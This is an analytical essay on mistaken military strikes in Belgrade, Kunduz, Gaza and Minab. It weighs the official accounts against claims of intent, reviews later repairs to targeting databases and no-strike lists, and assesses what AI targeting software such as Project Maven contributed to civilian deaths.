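A caller can stop a strike only by reaching someone with the authority to suspend it, or with a direct line to a person who has that authority. Whoever takes the call must also be able to identify which operation it is about, and needs a rule requiring a pause while they check whether the caller is right.

| What the warning needed | Belgrade | Kunduz |
|---|---|---|
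| A named recipient | Yes on 4 May; on 7 May the caller could not reach him and spoke to another officer | MSF had several contacts, but its log shows none who controlled the gunship |
| Authority to suspend | The headquarters had it, but nobody there saw a reason to use it | The ground commander had it, several relays away from the callers |
| A link from the caller's place to the operation | Yes, both sides were discussing the same target | Missing until shortly before the firing stopped |
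| A rule to pause while a doubt is open | The decision depended on what staff understood the caller to mean | No sign of one in the published accounts |

Better telephone contacts would have helped more in Kunduz than in Belgrade, where the CIA officer reached people handling the target and they still let the strike go ahead. A rule suspending any attack while a building's identity is in doubt might have saved the embassy. It would also have helped in Kunduz, even before anyone knew who was shooting. Headquarters could have told every aircraft firing in the city to hold, and if shells had kept landing on the hospital, it would have learned that they came from someone else.

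The objection to such a rule is that callers can be wrong or lie. An enemy who learned that one call stops an attack would make many false calls. Calling back on a number already on file would identify many of these, and MSF's staff were established contacts.

How sure the recipient must be depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm of carrying on if it is, and *C* the cost of pausing if it is not. Pausing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

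*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If bombing the wrong building is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, the recipient should pause whenever the chance that the caller is right exceeds one in 51, or about 2 per cent. If troops were about to be overrun, a needless pause would be much worse, which would raise *C* and the threshold. In Belgrade, a needless pause would have delayed an attack on an office building by a night or two. In Kunduz, the crew had seen nobody who appeared armed, and MSF noted that the American troops were not directly under fire.

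## Whether the official accounts hold

Most of the detailed evidence about the two strikes comes from the government that carried them out. American officials interviewed the witnesses, decided what to publish and concluded both times that nobody had meant to hit a protected building. China has never accepted that conclusion about Belgrade, and MSF refused to rely on a purely military inquiry into Kunduz.

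### What Pickering told Beijing

In his presentation of 17 June 1999, Pickering blamed the bombing on failures in locating the FDSP, in the databases and in the reviews. He also argued that the United States had no reason to attack the embassy, because President Clinton wanted better relations with China and needed its support in the UN Security Council to settle the Kosovo conflict. This is a good argument that the president didn't order the attack, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attack by a few officials who disliked his China policy.

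Pickering also rejected that theory, because the errors arose in three separate areas and some of those in the databases went back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. He called a conspiracy "just not conceivable". This was an overstatement, because a conspirator would not have had to arrange all three failures. He needed only to put the embassy's coordinates in the folder and to know, or guess, that the databases would not show the embassy at that location. Pickering made a stronger point when he said that investigators had found no evidence of such a person, although they were still interviewing people at the time.

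He admitted that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". In May, Defense Secretary Cohen had blamed outdated maps and problems in verifying the target. In the June account, the map was only a contributing error, and the main error was the officer's method of finding the address.

China demanded an apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment for those responsible. Its state newspapers called the bombing a deliberate punishment for opposing the war. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the Chinese government rejected the US explanation in June 1999 and again on 10 April 2000. Between those dates, the two governments agreed on compensation of $4.5 million for the victims and $28 million for the embassy. The payments are poor evidence of intent, since governments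 also pay for accidents, and American officials called the first one "voluntary" to avoid admitting legal liability. China's rejection is also weak evidence of intent. In Dumbaugh's account, China objected that the explanation was unsatisfactory and that the guilty had gone unpunished, but offered no evidence of an order to hit the embassy.

### The case for a deliberate strike

In October 1999 The Observer in London and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that the embassy bombing was deliberate. The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO* gives their main evidence. An intelligence officer who monitored Yugoslav broadcasts from Macedonia said that army signals disappeared for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Slobodan Milošević's residence on 23 April, then resumed from the embassy compound. A flight controller in Naples said that a map of "non-targets"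 showed the embassy in the right place. The Observer reported that NATO took the embassy off the list of non-targets after detecting the signals.

This contradicts the American account. Either the list had the new address until somebody removed it, or it had the old address all along, and a dated copy from April 1999 would show which. The flight controller and the American officials could both be right about the address if NATO's map was correct and the American databases were wrong. But the task force responsible for the target was also in Naples, so somebody there would have had a good chance of noticing the discrepancy.

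Several motives were in circulation.

| Proposed motive | Who raised it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| To silence a relay for the Yugoslav army, and possibly for Serb paramilitaries | The Observer and Politiken | Unnamed NATO officers |
| To stop China from studying cruise missile attacks and learning to counter them | The Observer | A reported suspicion |
| To punish China for opposing the war | Chinese state newspapers | China's public criticism of NATO |
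| To wreck Clinton's policy of closer ties with China | People in China, by Pickering's account | FAIR noted that CIA counter-proliferation officials had long fought that policy, and their office nominated the target |

The Observer also speculated that China had helped Yugoslavia in return for access to an American stealth aircraft that had crashed there. Even if all of this were true, it would show only a possible motive for bombing the embassy.

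The reporters named none of the NATO officers who told them the strike was deliberate. FAIR's *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing* (2000) says they included half a dozen current and former military and intelligence officials, one of them a four-star general, and that others came forward a month later. Several sources are better evidence than a single leak, but an officer listening to radio traffic in Macedonia could know where a signal came from without knowing why anyone chose a target. A French defence ministry report said the United States had planned and flown some missions, including this one, outside NATO's command. That would have made it easier for Washington to hit the embassy without telling its allies, but it also means that European officers in NATO were badly placed to know why the strike took place.

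Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said he knew of "not a single shred of evidence" for the story. He pointed to the records that the Americans had searched and presented to their allies, so his denial adds little to theirs. In a written answer that December, recorded in Hansard (1999), the British government again called the bombing a tragic accident. China's ambassador in Belgrade, Pan Zhanlin, later denied in a book that the embassy had relayed Yugoslav signals. His denial weakens the main motive the newspapers suggested for a deliberate strike, though he had an obvious interest in making it.

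The military analyst William Arkin offered an explanation that doesn't require The Observer's sources to have lied. He told Salon that signals were probably coming from the Hotel Yugoslavia, across the street from the embassy, and that people had confused the two. That same night, NATO also bombed the hotel, which housed a casino owned by the paramilitary leader known as Arkan. Arkin had just criticised the air campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch, so he was not an obvious apologist. FAIR objected that he had interviewed only American officers for his earlier article on the strike, although the accusations came from Europeans. His theory also doesn't explain the flight controller's story about the list.

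### Two reviews that found no intent

The New York Times published an investigation by Steven Lee Myers in April 2000. He drew on interviews with more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found "no evidence" of a deliberate act. FAIR complained that none of the unnamed officials he quoted was identified as European. The Politiken reporter and his colleagues had earlier said that nobody from the Times had contacted them. If nobody did so later, that is a surprising omission. According to In These Times, the New York Times's foreign editor considered The Observer's article "not terribly well-sourced".

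Myers's reporting went beyond the official account. He wrote that the CIA officer who doubted the target first raised the matter eight days before the strike, with an official at the mapping agency. The officer had heard that the FDSP was 1,000 yards from the nominated building, whereas Tenet testified that it was a block away. Myers called the sequence a "bizarre chain of missteps" and ended by quoting Porter Goss, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, who was confident that the strike was not deliberate "unless some people are lying to me". FAIR said that the FDSP was never bombed despite its supposed value, but Arkin said that NATO eventually bombed it.

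The reviewers all relied on the same records, which makes the chain of errors less bizarre than it looks. It is still a striking coincidence that the wrong building was an embassy, but a mistaken strike on an ordinary office block would have attracted little notice.

The second review came from a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It recommended against investigating the embassy bombing. It considered the aircrew blameless because they had been given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It did not discuss whether those officials might be criminally responsible. Amnesty International (2000) reported that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's overall recommendation not to investigate NATO's campaign.

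The committee acknowledged that it had worked only from documents, most of them public, and had spoken to nobody who directed or carried out the bombing. It tended to assume that NATO governments' explanations were honest. When the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about particular incidents, the reply took three months and was too general to answer them. On the embassy, the committee quoted Pickering and followed the American account closely, so citing its report as confirmation of that account would be circular.

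An accident still seems the better explanation. Tenet and Hamre gave Congress a detailed account under their own names, and it embarrassed the agencies they ran. The case for intent depends on officers whom only the two newspapers' reporters can question. But neither review publicly tested the American account against the original databases and target folder, so some doubt is reasonable.

### Kunduz: the story changes

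On the day of the Kunduz strike, an American military spokesman said that aircraft had fired on people threatening American forces and might have caused "collateral damage to a nearby medical facility". The Pentagon then said that insurgents had been firing directly on American troops. Two days later General Campbell corrected this and said that Afghan forces had reported being under fire and asked for help. Later that week he told the Senate that the decision to strike was American and that the hospital was "mistakenly struck".

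Each correction to the official accounts made the American position harder to defend, which is more typical of officials who spoke before they knew the facts than of a cover-up. Still, the corrections show that an official statement made in the first days is weak evidence of what happened.

Clark argued that MSF's findings made it hard to believe the strike was a mistake. The hospital was one of the few buildings in Kunduz with its lights on, and the gunship hit its main building repeatedly while leaving others in the compound comparatively untouched. This precision disproves the first statement, because the crew clearly aimed at the building they hit. It doesn't show that they knew the building was a hospital, since they would have fired just as precisely if they thought it was the headquarters of the Afghan security service.

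MSF wanted the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body for such inquiries, to investigate, and pressed President Obama to consent. The UN human rights chief also called for an investigation with published results, according to JURIST's *US report*. MSF said the attack lasted about an hour, while the Americans said it lasted half that. An outside investigator with the aircraft's recordings could easily have settled which was right. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Killing over Kunduz* (2016), describes five passes at 15-minute intervals, which would take at least an hour. But MSF had already described five passes over an hour, so his account may rest on the same evidence.

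### Who knew that it was a hospital

The Associated Press's *US Analysts Knew Afghan Site Was Hospital*, published within weeks of the strike, made the most serious allegation against the Americans. It reported that special operations analysts had been watching the hospital for days because they believed a Pakistani intelligence operative was using it to coordinate the Taliban. Their dossier included maps with the hospital circled. After the strike, some analysts concluded that the operative was dead and the attack was justified.

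The only source was an unnamed former intelligence official who had seen some of the documents. It was unclear whether the commanders behind the strike knew about the dossier. No public evidence supported the claims about the operative, and MSF said it had no Pakistani staff at the hospital. The official also said the ground commander had reported taking fire from the building. That is hard to reconcile with *U.S. troops could not see Afghan hospital during attack* (Dilanian, 2015), which reported that the troops were half a mile away and could not see the hospital.

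Other evidence confirms that Americans outside the crew knew of the hospital. Clark recounts that on 1 October an official in Washington asked MSF whether many Taliban were "holed up" there. According to Gregory, members of the special operations task force had come across the hospital on 29 September during a search for places to treat American wounded, and had emailed its location to the surveillance units supporting the operation.

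None of this shows that the people who chose the building knew it was a hospital. The military said that its investigators had interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that nobody involved knew they were striking a hospital. The aircraft crew's repeated questions about the compound support this, at least for the crew, since they would have had little reason to ask if they had meant to destroy a hospital.

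### What the Afghan force described

The Afghan special forces had a clearer motive. The Intercept's *The Radically Changing Story of the U.S. Airstrike on Afghan Hospital* (2015) reports that they had raided the hospital in July, claiming that an al-Qaeda member was a patient. After the strike, the Afghan interior ministry's spokesman said that 10 to 15 "terrorists" had been hiding inside. MSF denied that any fighters had used the hospital as a base, and the American inquiry found no gunfire from it. Some patients were wounded Taliban, but treating them did not remove the hospital's legal protection.

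May Jeong spent months on The Intercept's *Death from the Sky* (2016) and interviewed dozens of people, including officials, witnesses and survivors. She found great confusion about who was in charge, and that Afghan and American forces saw the situation differently. The journalist Matthieu Aikins asked whether Afghan troops had drawn the Americans into the attack because they mistrusted MSF, a question he also discussed in PBS NewsHour's *Did Afghan troops manipulate the U.S. into bombing Doctors Without Borders hospital*. Their interviews show that some Afghans thought the attack was justified, but this doesn't establish that Afghans planned it, because people often find reasons for an event after it has happened.

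The best evidence for manipulation is the location of the compound's arched gate. The American investigators called the description of the target vague, but Aikins thought it was rather specific, and it matched the hospital. When the crew asked which side of the compound the gate was on, the JTAC said the north, which is where the hospital's gate was. Gregory checked commercial satellite images and found that the security headquarters had its gate on the south, as the operator of the aircraft's television camera had also observed.

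So the description failed to distinguish the two buildings, and this detail pointed to the wrong one. Somebody may have deliberately described the hospital, but there are also innocent explanations. The crew had already mentioned the T shape and the arched gate to the JTAC, so he may partly have been echoing them. "North" could have been a guess or a slip, or an Afghan soldier may have had the wrong building in mind. Gregory's main objection to a plot is that the Afghans had first supplied the correct coordinates of the security headquarters. If they wanted the hospital destroyed, they would have had to improvise after the aircraft's crew picked it out by mistake.

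That is possible but seems unlikely. A transcript of what the Afghans told the JTAC would help settle the question. MSF asked for the description when the American report came out in April 2016.

### What the released report leaves out

The military blacked out much of that report. Gregory found that it withheld radio transcripts and interviews and repeatedly removed the times of events. The report included a satellite image of the hospital but none of the security headquarters, so readers could not compare the two. His *Rights and REDACTED* (Geographical Imaginations) contrasts this with an earlier American investigation, whose released file included the radio traffic and some combative interviews. Secrecy about sensors or names may be justified, but the earlier release shows that the military could publish radio traffic and interviews when it chose to.

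The legible parts of the released report complicate the public summary. Campbell said the headquarters at Bagram received the hospital's coordinates a minute before the firing and did not recognise them. Witnesses in the report said the transmission was broken and unreadable and that they asked several times for a repeat. They had thought the target was the city's prison and had sent a drone to watch it. At 2:20 the drone's crew found the place the gunship was actually attacking, and after checking the position the staff realised it was the hospital. According to the American timeline, the firing continued until 2:38.

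The ground commander also gave two reasons for the strike. One was to "soften" the target before an Afghan convoy arrived. The other was that he heard automatic fire and believed the convoy was already in contact with the enemy. The convoy was still about 9 kilometres away. The gunship's crew knew this, but he did not. These details make the decision to fire look less careful than the summary does, though they don't suggest that he knew about the hospital.

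### Whether recklessness is enough

General Votel argued that the Kunduz strike was not a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Intercept contrasted this with the Red Cross's definition, which covers violations committed intentionally or recklessly, though the state of mind required varies with the crime. Patricia Gossman of Human Rights Watch called liability for recklessness an established principle of customary law. The Pentagon's law of war manual describes a broader usage, long part of American military doctrine, in which any violation of the law of war is a war crime. The strike was a war crime in that broader sense, because the military's investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict.

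The ICTY committee on Yugoslavia also considered recklessness when it reviewed a NATO attack on a refugee convoy in Kosovo. It concluded that the aircrew and commanders had not shown "the degree of recklessness" that would sustain criminal charges, which implies that a greater degree could.

Votel's argument from intent is incomplete because it doesn't address whether anyone was reckless. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person misses a risk he should have noticed. Over Kunduz, the camera operator said he wanted to be "100 per cent sure" of the compound before anyone declared the people in it hostile. A prosecutor could argue that the crew therefore knew they might be about to kill civilians. The defence would answer that the crew asked for confirmation and got it from the man responsible for giving it. The answer depends on what each person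 understood at the time, and much of the evidence is in the withheld transcripts.

### If somebody chose the building knowingly

Whether the official accounts hold affects how much a correct no-strike list could have helped. If commanders knew that the building was an embassy and wanted it destroyed, a correct list could have saved it only if the check could block the strike against their wishes. In the Observer's version, the entry was correct until somebody removed it. Even a check that can block strikes offers no protection against a person who can remove entries from its list.

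Deception by someone at a lower level would have been easier to stop. If a CIA analyst had slipped the embassy's coordinates into the folder, every reviewer would still have had to miss them, and a current database would have shown that they were the embassy's. If an Afghan soldier had knowingly described the hospital, the American crew would not have been part of the deception, and a no-strike list on board could have warned them. In both cases, the check would not need to detect the lie, because it compares a position with a record, regardless of why someone chose that position.

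Whatever anyone's motives were, the data had gaps. For example, the 1997 American map showed the embassy in the wrong place, and the no-strike list omitted three other MSF sites in Kunduz.

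## What was repaired, and what failed again in later wars

American officials began closing such gaps soon after each strike. After Belgrade they worked mainly on the databases, and after Kunduz on getting the no-strike list to the people who fire. Two later strikes, in Gaza in 2024 and in Iran in 2026, test how much either kind of repair can prevent.

### Repairs after Belgrade

In 1999 the US government announced four changes. The agencies that keep the targeting databases set up a faster procedure for updating no-strike entries. Reporting became mandatory when a foreign embassy moved. American officials asked other governments where their diplomatic missions were. Target folders had to state how the target was located, so that readers could tell a surveyed position from one inferred from house numbers.

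The duty to report probably mattered most. Before the strike, reporting a move had been a job for "anybody", and nobody did it. A faster procedure helps only if someone reports the move, because otherwise the entry stays wrong. The requests to governments also provided a source independent of the existing databases. Together these changes made a second strike on an embassy listed at the wrong location much less likely, but they did little for schools and clinics, which open and move far more often and have no foreign ministry to confirm their addresses.

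In April 2000, CIA Director Tenet also dismissed one of the agency's officers and reprimanded six managers. He could discipline CIA staff who had located or reviewed the target, but other agencies ran the databases that contained the outdated entry.

Tenet had complained that keeping databases current was unrewarding work, and this probably changed little. Hess reported in May 2000 that the House intelligence committee had approved more money for modernising the National Security Agency, for CIA operations abroad and for technology at the mapping agency. He did not list upkeep of the targeting databases, though the mapping agency may have spent some of its share on this. Tenet also conceded in his strategy paper that the agencies would have to take "calculated risks in some areas of the world", because they could not watch everywhere closely. A military intelligence official told Hess that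 cooperation between the agencies had improved slightly but had a long way to go.

### Repairs after Kunduz

General Campbell ordered most of the Kunduz repairs himself, and CENTCOM listed them when it released the investigation.

| Repair | Fault it addressed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff load the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off | The crew left without the list, and the email with it never arrived | The copy on board lacks any site that staff list later |
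| Staff verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar ones | Three MSF sites in Kunduz were missing from the list | The hospital's own entry was already correct |
| Campbell ordered a review of targeting, reinforced the use of the list and issued a new targeting procedure | Planners left the list out of their plan | The procedure is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether crews must compare their aim point with the list |
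| MSF received contact details for the command centre of US Forces-Afghanistan | MSF's main contact was at NATO's separate mission | A different headquarters may be running the aircraft |
| More than 9,000 personnel took extra training on the rules of engagement | Some of those involved broke the rules | Trained people still forget steps under pressure |

Loading the list in advance was the best of these repairs because crews no longer needed a working satellite link in flight to get it. But it partly brings back the Belgrade problem of outdated data. A copy loaded on 22 October 2015 would have lacked MSF's three other sites in Kunduz, which staff added to the list the next day.

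Having a no-strike list on board also does not by itself prevent a mistaken strike. The crew over Kunduz had the coordinates of their intended target and still fired on a building 400 metres away. The new procedure addresses that mistake if it requires crews to check the building they are aiming at, but not if it only requires planners to check the requested target.

According to CENTCOM's account of the discipline, Campbell dealt with 12 of the 16 service members and passed on five cases to commanders in the United States. These add up to 17 because the officer he removed from command appears in both groups. Five people had to leave the theatre of operations, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew members. No public document shows anyone facing a court martial.

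Campbell's troops finished the extra training in November 2015, within two months of the strike. But most of his orders applied only to Afghanistan, and the wider reviews that the secretary of defense requested left each service and command to apply the lessons itself.

### A policy for every command

In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the department-wide Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. A year earlier, a drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians after the crew mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. The plan set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study such cases, placed specialists in the commands, and directed commands to guard against misidentification and confirmation bias, which had contributed heavily to the Kunduz strike. A department instruction of December 2023 turned much of the plan into standing policy.

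In 2025, under Austin's successor Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the centre. Wes Bryant, its senior adviser on precision warfare and targeting, was among those who left that year. US Africa Command also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

An annual report on civilian casualties, which Congress requires by law, survived the cuts. In the August 2026 edition, the department accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen the year before (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The department still counts some of the dead after a strike, but the cuts fell more heavily on the people who worked to prevent civilian deaths.

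The Defense Intelligence Agency has also been replacing the Modernized Integrated Database with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS. Analysts typed in and maintained the older system's records by hand. The agency designed MARS to draw on many sources and to use machine learning to help analysts notice changes, which is close to the automatic updating that Tenet suggested in 1999. MARS should shorten the time between a change on the ground and a change in the record. But if staff copy old records into it without checking them, they will copy any mistakes too.

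### World Central Kitchen: a plan that stopped short of the drone crew

The American repairs did not apply to Israel, but its strike on an aid convoy in Gaza also tested whether an organisation can protect its people by telling the military where they are. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drone operators fired on three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven of its workers. The workers had just delivered food to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, and the charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military beforehand.

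The Israeli military's inquiry, led by the retired general Yoav Har-Even, found that the military had received the agreed plan but had not used it when deciding to fire. The officers responsible had not read messages telling them that the workers would leave the warehouse in cars. The drone operators had seen an armed man on one of the aid trucks and thought that the cars leaving later were carrying Hamas fighters. They hit the first car, then the second, which some survivors had reached, and then the third. The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the operators could not see it through their camera at night. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal whom the Australian government sent to examine the case, also concluded that the Israelis had not knowingly attacked the charity.

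In Gaza, as in Kunduz, a charity gave correct information to the right army and it reached headquarters, but the people watching the target through a camera did not use it, and darkness hid the markings. Unlike in Kunduz, no antenna had failed. Officers had access to the messages but did not read them, so loading the data in advance would have helped only if someone had also made the crew look at it.

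The mistakes, however, were of different kinds. The gunship's crew could have checked their aim point against the coordinates they had received, but the Israeli operators had no second position to compare. They were following the cars they meant to follow but were wrong about who was inside.

A convoy is also harder to list than a hospital. If a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, a position three minutes old may be two kilometres out. A useful entry has to give a route, a time and a description of the vehicles, and somebody has to amend it whenever the plan changes. The switch from trucks to cars was the detail that mattered in Deir al-Balah.

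### Minab: a target record ten years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 people killed, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, including 168 children. President Trump blamed Iran, but on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had found the United States responsible.

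The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. According to the preliminary findings, officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. Just Security describes the fault as outdated "target coding". In the older database, the building would have needed a new function code when it became a school.

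Satellite pictures show one compound in 2013 and a wall between the school and the base by 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying an analysis by The Washington Post, dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. A record that treated the school as part of the base was therefore at least ten years out of date at the time of the strike. By comparison, Chinese diplomats had been in their new Belgrade embassy for about three years when it was bombed.

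None of these accounts reports that the school was on the no-strike list. It probably wasn't, because staff draw the initial list from records with protected codes, and this building had a military code. Somebody could still have nominated the school separately, but then the routine comparison of the no-strike and target lists should have exposed the conflict. Either the school had no entry or that comparison failed as well.

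Records were out of date in both Belgrade and Minab. In Belgrade, the outdated record concerned the embassy, while the intended target was a real agency in another building. In Minab, it concerned the target itself. Planners knew exactly where the building was but were wrong about what it had become.

A reviewer who searched the database around the aim point in Belgrade found no embassy and took that as reassurance. A reviewer who looked up the building in Minab would have found a record with a military code at that exact spot, which is much more convincing than an empty result. The record's position and base name were correct, and the base was still in use next door. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* counts signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school and other buildings.

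The misidentification probably also affected the timing, as it had in Belgrade. The missile arrived in the morning, while children were at school, and anyone who believed the building belonged to a naval base would have had no reason to wait until lessons were over.

Anyone who looked for the school could have found it, because it had a website with photographs of its pupils, much as the Chinese embassy had been in the phone book. Bryant, who had called in thousands of strikes as a JTAC before joining the civilian protection centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He also said that relying on outdated imagery was common. Both can be true, since people may often break a sound rule without consequences until a building's use changes. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the legal duty to verify targets, which underlies that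 rule.

### Warnings that people overrode

In the Belgrade case, one officer had doubts for a few days but could not get them across. Doubts about Minab went back further, and by the end some of them were being raised automatically.

Democratic senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the school's classification as early as 2019. The school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated" as a military target, and nobody removed it from the list in the almost seven years that the concern was on record. Kaine asked what formal procedure exists for raising such a concern and what happens to the target afterwards. These are good questions, because the CIA officer in 1999 had no such procedure.

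The Pentagon's platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts for old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them, CNN's sources said in July 2026. Common Dreams quotes the report as saying the intelligence needed to be "re-vetted". According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. They said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

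So the database used for targeting lacked information that another system already had, as had happened with the 1997 report of the embassy's address. Automatic collection, the repair that Tenet wanted, had partly worked. But the transfer between the two systems failed, and those involved then decided to continue without the information.

The revalidation is harder to reconcile with the alerts, since a target that reviewers keep approving should not look stale. One possible explanation is that an entry's age can be counted from its last approval or from the last observation of the site. Suppose an analyst describes a site from a picture taken in 2013, and reviewers approve the entry in 2017, 2020 and 2023. In 2026, the entry is three years old by the first count and 13 by the second. If each reviewer only confirms that the entry matches the file, the approvals are another case of circular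 validation, and the recent date on the form makes the entry look more current than it is.

The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, which is plausible given the long target list. But planners can estimate how long such work will take. In an invented example, if 600 entries had carried alerts and each needed four hours of an analyst's time, 50 analysts working 12 hours a day could have finished in four days. The real backlog may have been much larger, but commanders could still have started with the targets nearest to civilian buildings or left the unchecked ones off the first day's list.

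They could do this because they knew where the war would be. Nancy Pelosi's 1999 objection about Yugoslavia applies more strongly here. The school was on a preselected list, in a country the United States had been watching for decades, and no troops in contact with the enemy were asking for the building to be destroyed.

### An inquiry held back

Repairs depend on someone finding out what went wrong and telling those who need to know. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. They also said nobody had ordered the third by early July.

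They also said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigators' interviews, so that commanders still attacking Iran could not learn from them. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of checks. That could justify a slow final report, but it is a poor reason to keep early findings about old target data from people choosing targets that week.

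The investigating officer submitted his findings to Central Command in April. Associated Press (2026) noted in July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the government still had not accepted blame or published the results. In mid-October, more than seven months after the strike, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections. By comparison, Tenet and Hamre testified publicly within three months of the Belgrade strike, and the redacted Kunduz report came out just under seven months after that strike.

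Much of what is known about Minab therefore comes from anonymous officials. They agree that the data was old, and the satellite pictures support this. The claims about alerts and commanders' motives come from fewer people, and the full report could change them.

### What part the software played

Officials have said that an AI system is unlikely to have caused the error in Minab, according to Just Security, though investigators were still considering the possibility in the spring. The dates support the officials' view. The description of the school as part of the base fits the site as it stood before 2016, and the American military first used its main AI targeting software, Project Maven, in December 2017. The mistake therefore probably predates Maven, though Maven could have carried it forward.

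The target probably also passed through Maven in some form. The software combines pictures and reports from drones, satellites and radar in one display and identifies potential targets. The Pentagon gave it long-term status and funding in March 2026. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and that Maven and Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, helped process intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. According to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, staff build the target databases on Maven, and an entry might not be reviewed again until commanders consider striking it. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed what the software did with this building.

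Speed is the most plausible link between the two. Hudson writes that with the software, planning that used to take weeks was done in real time. If staff can prepare many more targets in a day but an analyst still needs several hours to check a building's current use, the checks become the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. Nothing published so far shows that this happened in Minab, although "expediency" would be consistent with it.

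Engineers first trained Maven's computer vision for a narrower task, picking out people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its use one night in 2019, when American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer called Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

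Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether the men in it were fighters. Detecting more objects gives commanders more of these judgments to make, and they may have less time for each.

### The Somalia figures

Advocates of such software argue that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, tried to test this claim in a study by Namir Shabibi, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the country in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the main numbers as follows.

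| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled, so deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

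The change in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate had not changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four.

A larger problem with the design, which Shabibi acknowledges, is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Looser rules would tend to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without Maven. Comparing Somalia with a similar country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive might separate the two effects, but there is no obvious candidate.

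The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Suppose Maven assisted 30 of the 153 strikes and halved the chance of civilian casualties in those, from 20 per cent to 10. It would have prevented civilian casualties in three strikes, out of about 31 that would have caused them without it. Nobody could detect a change that small in these totals, whether it was a reduction or an increase. Shabibi writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

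The study's headline claim, that civilian deaths rose when AI arrived, is true, but the data can't show that AI caused the rise. Airwars also found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. This more modest finding is better supported, and anyone who claims that Maven did reduce harm should be able to cite evidence.

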